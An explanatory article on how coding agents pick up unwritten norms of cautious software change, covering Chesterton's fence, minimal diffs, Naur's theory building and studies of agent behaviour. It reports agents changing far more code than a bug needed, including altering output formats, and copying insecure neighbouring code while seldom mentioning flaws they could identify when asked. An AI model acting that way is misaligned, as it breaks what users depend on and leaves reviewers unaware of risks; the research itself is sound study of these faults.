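# Teaching coding agents the unwritten norms of cautious software change

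## Cautious change as a professional norm, and where it is recorded

Engineering conservatism is the professional habit of changing working software only as much as needed, after understanding why it is the way it is, and keeping a way to undo the change. Much of a programmer's work is on programs that people already depend on, where a change can break something far from the edited line. So experienced engineers develop habits that can look slow from outside. They ask why a strange line exists before deleting it, fix a bug without cleaning up the untidy function next to it, and follow agreed steps before touching a live system.

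Few teams have written these habits down in full. For a long time they had little need to, because newcomers learned from the people around them. Some of the same work is now done by coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run software through tools over many steps. An agent doesn't work alongside colleagues in this way, so it can only learn a project's repository norms from other sources. These norms are the ways the project's engineers make changes, and they may be firm requirements, recommendations or just settled practice.

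### Three cautious habits

The best known of these habits, Chesterton's fence, is named after an example in *The Thing* (1929) by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. The book collects essays that he wrote for Catholic publications, according to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57*. One of them, a defence of the family household, opens with a fence across a road. A reformer sees no use in the fence and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton argues that somebody built it for some reason, and that nobody can judge whether the reason was good before knowing what it was. The principle still allows someone who has learned the fence's history to remove it if its purpose was bad or has lapsed.

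Programmers use the name Chesterton's fence for the rule that nobody should remove a thing until they know why somebody put it there. In a blog post, John D. Cook passed on David Curran's remark that Chesterton's parable applies to software maintenance. A reader replied with a case from Dell in the late 1980s. The start-up code of Dell's computers contained an instruction that jumped to the next instruction, which did nothing but cause a tiny pause. The comment beside it read "someone thinks we should delay here". No one at the company knew why. Every developer who saw the line wanted to delete it, but none dared. Another reader objected that a purpose can be lost for good, in which case following the rule strictly preserves old accidents along with old precautions.

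A diff, or patch, is the set of lines that a change adds, removes or alters, and the norm of the minimal diff is to keep that set to what the task requires. Suppose a shop's checkout code rounds prices down when it should round to the nearest cent. The engineer making the one-line repair notices poor variable names and an old-fashioned loop, but leaves them for another day or proposes fixing them in a separate change. Chromium, the open-source browser project, has this norm in writing and says contributors should keep refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) apart from changes in behaviour. A reviewer can then check the refactoring quickly, and if the new behaviour causes trouble, the author can withdraw it without also withdrawing the refactoring. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines over-editing as the tendency to change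 more than necessary, a fault that even a working patch can have.

Change management covers the agreed steps around a change: approval by a second person, freezes during which nobody ships anything, staged release to a few users before the rest, and rollback to the previous version. One command can rename a column in a test copy of a customer database, but on the live system the same command breaks every running program that still uses the old name. A careful team adds the new column beside the old one, copies the data across, moves the programs over one at a time, and drops the old column only after some weeks without problems, keeping a backup throughout. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a lighter, everyday form of change management at Google, where a developer typically needs at least one reviewer's approval before a change can enter the main code,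 and a failed automatic check blocks the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it.

### Does the size of a change matter?

Engineers usually defend small changes because reviewers can actually read them and because there are fewer possible causes when something breaks. Two studies of human developers provide quantitative evidence for this, though they support slightly different claims.

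In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack: 2,465 compiled components, built from about 45 million lines of code. For each component they counted the lines that developers had added or changed between the two versions, and set eight ratios against the number of defects per thousand lines. The simplest ratio is

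churned share = (lines added + lines changed) / total lines.

Its rank correlation with defect density was 0.883, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. The correlation for the share of a component's files that had changed was almost as high, at 0.868. A statistical model using absolute counts accounted for about 5% of the variation in defect density, while a model using the eight ratios accounted for 81%. A model using the ratios and fitted on two thirds of the components ranked the remaining third by defect density very accurately.

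Goel and colleagues cite this result as evidence that change size predicts defects, which slightly overstates what the data show. The study measured components over a whole release cycle rather than individual diffs. Of its eight ratios, the one closest to the size of an individual change (lines worked on, divided by the number of changes) had the weakest correlation, 0.262. Developers may also have rewritten some components heavily because those components already had problems. The study best supports the advice to leave as much of a working component alone as possible, and gives weaker support to the idea that splitting the same work into smaller pieces makes it safer.

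The better evidence for that idea concerns code review. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The median change at Google touched 24 lines, compared with 44 at the chip maker AMD and 263 at the telecoms firm Lucent in earlier research. Larger changes drew more comments, up to an average of 12.5 on changes of around 1,250 lines, but that is only one comment per hundred lines, and earlier studies cited in the paper found fewer useful comments on larger changes. The Google data come from one company with strict expectations about quick review, and some of the harm from slower review occurs only if reviewers stop reading closely.

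Google's *Small CLs* also sets a written rule that a changelist (CL), meaning a single proposed change, should be one self-contained change. A hundred lines is usually reasonable and a thousand is usually too large, and a reviewer may reject a change for its size alone. There is no hard limit, and the guide leaves the decision to the reviewer's judgement, so part of the norm remains unwritten.

### Knowledge that stays with people

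Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave this leftover part its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He was thinking of scientists, whose work rests on inherited practices and prior judgements as well as on stated results. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that the hunches and informed guesses behind a discovery may aim at truth even if no one could state them as propositions. Similarly, a reviewer who feels that a diff is doing too much at once may be right without being able to say where the limit is.

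The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the corresponding case for programs in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle rather than Polanyi. He argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

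His main example is a good compiler built by group A, which group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full annotated code, many pages of design discussion, and personal advice from group A. When group B submitted its designs for review, group A immediately found several major cases where group B had ignored facilities already built into the compiler and proposed patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

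Naur argued that programmers know at least three things their documents don't contain: how the program corresponds to the affairs of the world it deals with, why each part is as it is, and how best to fit in a new demand. Fitting in a new demand depends on seeing that it resembles something the program already does, and he held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the likeness between two faces. Several changes may therefore all produce the right behaviour while only some suit the program's design, and tests of behaviour alone cannot tell them apart. Naur called the programmers' knowledge the program's "theory". He concluded that a program "dies" when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if it goes on running, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is strictly impossible.

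That last claim matters for coding agents because documentation and code are most of what they have. It's also the least well supported part of the essay. Naur relied on a couple of cases from his own experience or from people he knew. In the compiler case, he says the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked. The case shows that a capable team failed to use written knowledge. It doesn't show that nobody could have written the knowledge down or that no reader could have used it.

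"Unwritten" can mean two things here. Somebody at Dell, or at its supplier, presumably once knew why the delay was there and could have typed the reason in a sentence. That rationale (the recorded or remembered reason for a piece of code, a rule or a change) is missing because no one bothered to record it. The sense that a patch doesn't fit a design is harder to put into words. Naur compared learning it to learning a musical instrument, which students do by playing under supervision.

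### Where traces of the norms survive

Many norms that engineers never write down as rules still leave traces in a project's repository, which stores its files and their history, and in discussions about the project.

Existing code sets precedents that later changes may imitate. If forty functions report errors in the same way, the forty-first probably should too, though some of the forty may be old mistakes. Tests record which behaviour somebody cared enough to protect. One of Cook's readers suggested that, roughly, code records how a thing gets done, tests record what gets done, and documentation records why. Another compared tests to a robot that measures a fence every morning, which would still leave people not knowing whether the road needs the fence.

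Version history is a better place to look for reasons. A commit is a saved change with an author, a date and a message. The message may describe the crash or customer complaint that prompted an odd line, or it may be as vague as "fix bug". Commits also show which files tend to change together and which changes developers later reverted.

Engineers state norms most often in code review comments, usually because someone has just broken one. These comments are attached to pull requests, which are proposed changes that others review before they join the main code. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, classified hundreds of comments at Microsoft and found that reviews concerned defects less than developers expected. At Google, only 2 of the 44 engineers whom Sadowski and colleagues surveyed about a recent change reported that the comments had found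 a bug. Developers in their first year there typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, which fits the researchers' view that people use review to teach one another a codebase and settle its norms. Each comment responds to a particular diff, so anyone mining comments for norms often has to guess the general rule behind it.

Style guides record the general rules an organisation has agreed on, mostly about naming and layout, and sometimes about the size and scope of a change. They seldom explain a particular line of code. Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are newer. They are text files in a project for coding agents to read, and they typically list the commands for building and testing the software, some local conventions, and things the agent should not change.

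Much is not recorded in any of these places. Google's reviewers told Sadowski and colleagues that misunderstandings arose because they did not know whether a change was an urgent fix or merely nice to have. People fill such gaps by asking, but Abseil's *Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter on how Google's engineers learn from each other, notes that engineers there are sometimes reluctant to admit that they don't understand something.

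### How a coding agent could acquire a norm

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes a coding agent through a harness, a program that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The harness passes the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, perhaps to open a file or run the tests, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats, often dozens of times, until the model stops and leaves behind a diff. The next run starts with no memory of the last unless someone has arranged for notes to carry over. In Naur's terms, every run is an attempted revival, in which a new programmer works on a program without being able to consult the people who made it.

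An agent can learn a norm through training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, including public code and the discussions around it. In later training, developers reward or demonstrate the behaviour they want. Training suits habits that most projects share, such as keeping a diff small, but it cannot teach the agent why one company's private start-up code contains a delay.

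Text given to the model at the start of a run, such as an instruction file, style guide or task description, can supply that reason, but only if somebody knew it and wrote it down. Even then, the rest of the text also influences the model and may weaken the reason's effect.

The remaining route is for the agent to search the project's history. It can look up who last changed a line, read the commit message and find the old review discussion, which gives it access to material that no one would have thought to put in an instruction file. But the agent has to decide to search, and a line that looks merely pointless gives little sign that there is anything to find.

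None of these routes includes years of working beside people who already have the habit, which Naur thought essential. How far can a coding agent learn the norms of cautious change without that experience, and how could anyone check whether it has learned them?

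## What existing code reveals about a project's norms

A coding agent usually first encounters a project's norms in the existing code, because it has to read files before changing them. Those files rarely explain developers' choices, but they show what developers built and what they left in place. Machine learning researchers have a theory of how much an observer can learn from such evidence about what people want.

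### Reading wishes from a finished state

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts with a household robot. Alice asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door will walk straight over the vase. But Alice has been moving around this room for some time, and the vase is still whole. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

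The paper turns this thought into a calculation. The robot knows how the room works, for instance that a broken vase stays broken, and it has a list of features that might matter to Alice, such as the number of broken vases or whether somebody is standing on a carpet. It takes a candidate set of wishes, written θ, which gives each feature a weight. It then works out how Alice would have behaved with those wishes before the robot arrived. The model of Alice is forgiving: she nearly always takes the better action when much depends on it, and acts almost at random when little does. Finally, the robot considers every past that could have ended in the room as it now stands, and adds up their probabilities:

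p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the state the robot observes, and the robot's best guess about Alice is the θ that makes s₀ most probable. An intact vase is much more probable if Alice disliked breaking vases, so broken vases get a negative weight. Walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so the robot learns very little about carpets from the room. The robot adds the inferred wishes to its instructions and walks round the vase.

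This differs from leaving everything alone. In another test, a toy train ran round a track near the robot's route. A comparison robot, which was penalized for any departure from the features it first observed, broke the train at once so that its position would stop changing. In a further test, the train needed a new battery to keep running. Robots that avoided side effects did not deliver the battery unless their penalty was small and their instructions mentioned the train. The robot using the inference saw a running train and one battery fewer than at the start, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the battery.

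All of this happened in tiny grid worlds, with features the researchers had chosen by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced several of the hand-built parts with learned ones and recovered some skills of simulated robots, in some cases from a single observed state. For software, the harder requirement is knowing how the world works. Shah's robot can predict what happens to a vase when somebody steps on it, but a coding agent looking at an odd line often can't predict what would happen without it, which is what it needs to find out.

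### Goals and mistakes can look the same

The robot's inference also depends on Alice being fairly good at getting what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how much an observer can learn without assuming that. They describe a person with a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into behaviour, including biases and errors). An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

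Any R can pass this test, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Suppose that every part of a web service returns customer numbers as integers. The team may have wanted integers, or wanted text and made the same mistake every time, or never cared and copied the first file. Reading more files of the same kind won't settle the matter, because all three explanations predict them. The problem remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation.

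Preferring the simplest explanation cannot separate a goal from its opposite, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both a person's goal and their way of planning. If both parts of a sensible pair are reversed, the person wants the exact opposite and also plans to get the opposite of what they want. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the program grows only by two minus signs.

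They also conjecture, from qualitative arguments, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than empty accounts such as "wants nothing, follows a fixed script". This claim is less secure than the argument from reversal, which doesn't depend on it. They conclude that an observer has to bring "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as acting sensibly, which observation alone cannot supply.

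Most developers want programs that don't crash, and they usually write roughly what they mean. Engler, Chen and colleagues relied on both assumptions in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* to extract undocumented rules from operating system source code. Their tool looked for beliefs that the code implies. If a line reads memory through a pointer (a variable holding a memory address), an author who wanted safe code must have believed that the pointer was valid. If a later line checks whether the same pointer is empty, the two beliefs conflict. Either the check is needless or the earlier line is a bug, and the code alone doesn't show which. An agent that deletes the check as redundant may be deleting the only sign of the bug.

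Other beliefs can be inferred from the code only tentatively. For example, a call that locks some data, followed by a call that unlocks it, may be a coincidence. But if the two calls appear together in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably an error. The tool found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD by ranking exceptions this way.

Counting works well for rules of this kind, but it relies on the majority being right. A mistake that everybody makes looks like a rule, and so does a habit that doesn't matter.

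### A worked example: the unexplained check

Engler's statistics need many examples of the same pattern, but the code equivalent of Chesterton's fence is usually a single odd line. For example, an online shop's refund function might check whether the refund is zero before contacting the bank, and stop if it is. The check has no comment or test, and nothing else in the program seems able to produce a refund of zero, so it is unclear whether the check serves a purpose. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

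Suppose that 40% of unexplained checks in this codebase still serve a purpose. Developers have since rewritten the function four times and the check is still there. Suppose also that each of them thought about the check, and that a developer who does so keeps a useful check with probability 0.95 and a useless one with probability 0.60. The second figure is fairly high because people often leave harmless things alone. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, gives

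odds after = (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.95 / 0.60)⁴ ≈ 0.67 × 6.28 ≈ 4.2

Odds of 4.2 to 1 equal a probability of 81%. After a single rewrite, the probability would have been 51%, so most of the confidence comes from repeated survival. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their grid worlds, where the robot became surer that Alice cared about the vase when it assumed she had been active for longer.

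The result depends almost entirely on what the developers did when they reached the line.

| At each of the four rewrites | Chance of survival if useful | Chance of survival if useless | Probability of a purpose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer weighed the check and felt free to delete it | 0.95 | 0.60 | 81% |
| There was a one-in-ten chance that the developer weighed it | 0.995 | 0.96 | 43% |
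| The developer weighed it but hardly dared to delete it | 0.95 | 0.93 | 42% |
| Nobody looked at it | 1 | 1 | 40% |

If nobody read the check during the four "rewrites", it would have survived whether or not it was useful, so its survival doesn't change the probability that it is useful. Perhaps the "rewrites" were an automatic formatter and three moves to another folder. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as an implicit human choice from the states it might have been in, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a line nobody read, because nobody chose to keep it.

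Shah and colleagues designed a room that shows the danger. The vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken, so the robot could learn nothing from finding it intact. The robot gave broken vases a weight close to zero and walked over the vase, in effect treating a lack of evidence as a lack of importance. In the refund example, that would mean dropping from 40% to nearly zero, which the arithmetic doesn't support. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it had to consider routes on which she might have met the vase, and it left the vase intact.

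Nobody at Dell dared to delete the mysterious delay, so its long survival was very weak evidence that it was needed. The more strictly a team follows Chesterton's rule of leaving code in place until someone knows why it is there, the less the code's survival shows that it is needed.

The calculation also assumes that the four developers are independent. If the last three kept the check only because the first had kept it, the answer is close to 51% again. The starting figure of 40% would also be too high for a check that an earlier coding agent had added for no reason. An agent that sees only the current files has none of these facts. *Learning to Commit* (Li, 2026) points out that a snapshot of a repository gives the final state of the code but not the pattern of changes that led to it.

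### Six choices with two right answers

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials to test what coding agents do with existing code. In each trial, an agent could write the same feature in two equally correct ways, and the researchers recorded which way it chose. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol, running in OpenAI's Codex.

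Most of the trials used a small Python web service for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints, which are addresses where the service answers one kind of request. Three created, updated and listed tasks, and three did the same for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. Hidden tests accepted either option in the choice under study, so they could not bias the agent's decision.

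In the first stage, Zhu and colleagues removed all six endpoints, leaving the agents no example to imitate. The agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they returned identifiers as numbers and wrote field names with underscores. The researchers observe that each default is the most direct way to write the feature, and that an agent would need a reason from outside the task to choose the other version.

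In the second stage, the repository contained the endpoints again. When all six used the version that agents do not choose by default, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. Agents had chosen a dictionary lookup in 59 of 60 runs on an empty repository, but they never chose it when every endpoint used a chain of if-statements.

The task description at this stage told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code but did not name the choice. The near-perfect score therefore measures how well agents find and apply a convention when told to. It doesn't show that they would have looked for one unprompted.

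### Which examples the agents followed

The researchers then varied how many files used the alternative version, and which ones. Each entry below is the number of runs that adopted the alternative, out of 60 across the four agents (59 in one case). All the project files used the baseline in the first three columns of counts, and all the task files used it in the last.

| Choice | Baseline | Alternative | 1 task file | 2 task files | 3 task files | 3 project files |
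|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | number | text | 13 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field name | project_id | projectId | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Shape of the answer | plain | wrapped in a "data" field | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| Yes/no field | completed | is_completed | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Missing item | report the error on the spot | pass it to a central handler | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Priority labels | if-statements | dictionary lookup (the agents' default) | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |

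Overall, adoption rose from 0% with no supporting task file to 21% with one, 49% with two and 96% with three. With three supporting project files, adoption was only 4%. The agents had seen the project files. In all 45 runs where Sonnet had to choose an identifier format and some project files used text, those files had appeared in its input. In 22 of those runs, it discussed the conflict before following the task files.

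Following the nearest code is often sensible, and a reviewer who maintains the task endpoints might insist on it. But an agent that does this may not follow a project-wide norm in parts of the code where the existing examples break it. The task files were both closer to the new code and more similar to it in subject matter, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Project files had some influence when they matched the task files. Sonnet wrapped its answer in a "data" field in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files did so, and in all 15 when the project files did too.

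Where an example appears in the task files could matter more than how many examples there are. Sonnet adopted the example's field naming in 11 of 15 runs when the one example was in the "list" file. It never did so when the example was in the "create" or "update" file, or when both of those files had one. With two examples, gpt-6-sol never adopted text identifiers when the examples were in the "create" and "update" files, but did in all 15 runs when they were in the "update" and "list" files. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus's choice of identifier.

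Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the "list" file influenced the agents so much. One plausible reason is that listing tasks resembles the new job, since both read tasks and return them, while the other two files change the stored data. If so, the agents were doing roughly what Naur thought essential to programming, seeing which existing part a new demand resembles. They were certainly not counting every example equally, which is how Engler's tool works.

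To test whether the results held beyond their own small service, the researchers rewrote parts of four public web services in Python, Go and TypeScript. The agents followed the local code's error handling in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify, and its response format in 355 of 417. Sonnet never adopted the "data" field in 30 runs on the Go service, although all the local code used it. Code from sibling resources had no detectable effect. The findings about the number and placement of examples still come from one small Python service, with fifteen runs per condition.

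### When a new instruction conflicts with old code

In the last stage, Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints conflict with a target version and gave the agent guidance favouring that version. They tested two agents, Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-6-sol, on two choices, the identifier format and the shape of the answer. A run succeeded if the code passed the tests and used the target version.

| Guidance in the task description | Successes out of 60 |
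|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example of the target | 38 |
| A written rule that takes priority over existing code | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

With the example alone, gpt-6-sol succeeded every time, and all the failures came from Sonnet. Sonnet never switched to text identifiers, and it wrapped the answer in 8 of 15 runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example acts as one more precedent, competing with six others.

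The written rule differed from the code example in two ways, though. It described the target in words, and it also said that it "takes precedence" over the existing code. A code example with that statement might have done just as well, and a rule without it might have done worse. The experiment supports the advice to state in writing which of two conflicting sources should take priority.

The rule worked equally well in an instruction file, where agents succeeded in all 60 runs, compared with none without a rule. In the four public services, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. Agents would presumably follow an outdated rule just as readily.

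### Copying without knowing the reason

Zhu and colleagues wrote the precedents themselves, and both versions of every choice worked. In 359 of 360 runs, then, agents followed choices that had no reason behind them. This is the right behaviour for a norm that is only settled practice, because the purpose of such a norm is consistency.

Suppose a real service returns identifiers as text because some of them are very long. JavaScript, the language of web browsers, represents whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, so a browser would silently alter a longer identifier that arrived as a number. The text format is therefore a constraint, not just a habit. An agent that copies the neighbouring files will produce the same correct diff in either case, so nobody can tell from the diff whether the agent knew the difference.

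The difference matters when somebody asks for numbers, because an engineer who knew the reason would object. In the last stage, the agents switched almost every time a written rule required it. But switching would not have broken any of the code in those trials, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have noticed a constraint if there had been one.

Existing code can also be wrong, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when it is. The researchers took 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where a careless implementation creates a known security flaw, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again. They tested agents on two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safeguard, such as a check that the program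 does not read past the end of a block of memory. They then ran an attack on each result to see whether the flaw had returned.

All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The tasks didn't tell the agents to follow existing code, so the copying that Zhu and colleagues observed also happens without such an instruction. The five agents included the newer and stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

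The size of the effect is specific to tasks like these, where the agent needs the surrounding code to do the job and the researchers made sure there was a close example to follow. When agents wrote separate web applications alongside existing ones, the gap between working beside secure and insecure code averaged 7.8 points. Insecure neighbours made little difference when their flaws could not occur in the new application, which suggests that the agents were imitating particular patterns rather than lowering their standards generally.

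In the C and C++ projects, telling the agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap for all five, to as much as 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the web applications, the agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code when given the warning than when told to follow the style. Sun and colleagues conclude that caution makes agents rely less on all existing code and doesn't help them pick out the bad parts.

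Lack of knowledge explains only some of this. After three of the agents had written flawed code, the researchers asked them to review it for bugs, and they identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. Such explanations are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model, but here they agree with the experiment, in which only that other code had changed. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

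Each copy that a team accepts then becomes a precedent for the next change. Sun and colleagues did not follow a project through successive changes, but when they told agents to follow the existing style in the web applications, five insecure pieces of neighbouring code did more harm than one. Copying also makes existing code weaker evidence of a project's norms. Engler's argument from 999 cases in 1,000 treats the cases as roughly independent. If an agent wrote most of them by imitating the first, together they are little better evidence than the first alone.

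## Measuring whether an agent changes more than it needs to

Tests can show that a patch works, but they seldom show whether it made unnecessary changes. Measuring this requires a standard for how much change a task needs, and researchers have tried two. One compares the patch with a repair already known to be minimal. The other splits the patch into parts and checks which ones the program doesn't need. The two standards can rank the same two patches in opposite orders, and they have led to different conclusions about coding agents.

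### Distance from a known fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) created their own bugs so that the minimal repair for each would be known. They took 400 short Python problems with correct solutions and tests, and altered each solution in one or two places, for instance by changing < to <= or shifting the end of a range by one. They kept an altered solution only if it failed the tests. The minimal repair is to reverse the alteration. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the repairs change a single token (one word, number or symbol of code), and none changes more than two lines.

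The researchers then asked language models to fix each function. They defined the distance d between two pieces of code as the smallest number of tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer piece. If C is the corrupted function, G the known fix and M the model's version, then

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of zero means that the model changed as much as the known fix did. As an invented example, take a shop's function for adding up a basket, which subtracts where it should add:

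```
total = 0
for p in prices:
    total -= p
return total
```

These lines contain 13 tokens, and the known fix changes one of them from "-=" to "+=". Two other repairs also give the right total. One makes the same correction and adds a check at the top, "if prices is None: return 0". The other replaces all four lines with "return sum(prices)".

| Repair | Tokens edited | Tokens in the longer version | Distance | Excess |
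|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fix | 1 | 13 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Known fix and added check | 8 | 20 | 0.400 | 0.323 |
| return sum(prices) | 12 | 13 | 0.923 | 0.846 |

The last repair is shorter than the original, and many programmers would prefer it. It still has by far the largest excess, because the formula measures how much the code differs from the original, not how long or clumsy the result is.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

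One of the 400 functions had a boundary that was off by one, and a one-line correction passed all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version passed the same five tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

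Across the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 92% of the functions with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 repaired 81% with an average excess of 0.30. Neither a larger model nor more reasoning before the answer reliably reduced the excess.

To find out what the extra edits were, the researchers collected 530 working repairs from five models, each repair with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted these repairs into categories, and one repair could fall into several.

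| Category | Share of repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task afresh instead of repairing the code |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed the outputs or side effects |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added plots or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or fixed data |

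Contract drift is probably the most dangerous of these in working software. One function recorded processor measurements in a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 repaired the function's bugs but also changed the file format to a single JSON array. The tests still passed, but any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working. The share for this category is the least certain, because five models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately about it.

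To check whether these scores match what engineers mind, three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases. For faithfulness to the original code, the figure was 96.9%. The result for ease of review is more informative, since faithfulness is close to what the formula computes. The panel was small, and its members were acquaintances of the researchers. In a separate audit of 100 working repairs with high excess, one reader found unnecessary edits in 79 and a reasonable alternative fix in 17, so roughly one high score in six may be a case like "return sum(prices)".

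Part of the excess depends on the wording of the request. The standard prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the share of functions repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The models could therefore make smaller repairs than they did by default, although about two thirds of the excess remained.

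A stricter instruction, which limited Qwen3-14B to three changed lines, had a larger effect. The model's excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024, and it repaired about as many functions as before. But no repair in this benchmark needed more than two lines, and nobody knows the right limit for a real bug beforehand.

### Patch size in whole repositories

A ten-line function leaves little room for new tests, documentation or edits to other files. SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary maintenance. It consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests and the developers' own patch. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 automated repair systems with the developers' patches. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines and 13% more files. The median increase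 in cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program, was 44% higher than for the developers' patches.

Raw line counts exaggerate the problem for some systems because they left new tests or scripts for reproducing the bug in their patches. Four systems changed more than eleven times as many lines as the developers, and each left such files in at least 136 of its successful patches.

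Luo and colleagues also found little difference between systems with and without an explicit instruction to keep patches small. Those with the instruction changed 209% more lines than developers, and those without it changed 191% more. Zhu, Lim and Kan's result for short functions seems to conflict with this, and it is better evidence that the wording has an effect because they changed one clause and kept everything else the same. The 28 systems differ in many other ways, and people may have been most likely to add the instruction to systems that already made the largest changes. However, Zhu, Lim and Kan's result doesn't show that the effect would be as large for an agent working through a whole repository.

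As a remedy, Luo and colleagues trained a small model, called RECAP, to rewrite a finished patch more concisely. When they attached it to four of the systems, the average excess in changed lines fell from 242% to 4%, and the number of solved tasks rose for three systems and fell slightly for the fourth. The rewriting broke 93 of the patches that had worked, about 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed. That is a net gain on a benchmark, but a team that has already tested and approved a patch would care more about the 93. RECAP can also rerun the tests and restore the original patch if the shorter one fails, which prevents every breakage that those tests can detect.

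Shortening a patch without breaking it proved to be a separate skill. When Luo and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten patches this way, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. An early version of RECAP, trained only to imitate concise patches, solved fewer tasks than the same model without any training. They conclude that "optimizing a single minimality metric is a trap".

### Taking a patch apart

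Size alone doesn't reveal whether the additional lines do anything useful. Goel and colleagues therefore tested the pieces of each patch separately. They used 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a harness for coding agents. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, put one block at a time back to its original state, and reran the task's tests. A block counts as needed if the tests fail without it. For the code in a patch,

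necessity = needed code blocks / all code blocks

Their example is a function that should return nothing when given an empty date but raises an error instead. An agent's patch has four blocks: an input type check, a debugging message, the actual fix, and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the necessity is 1/4.

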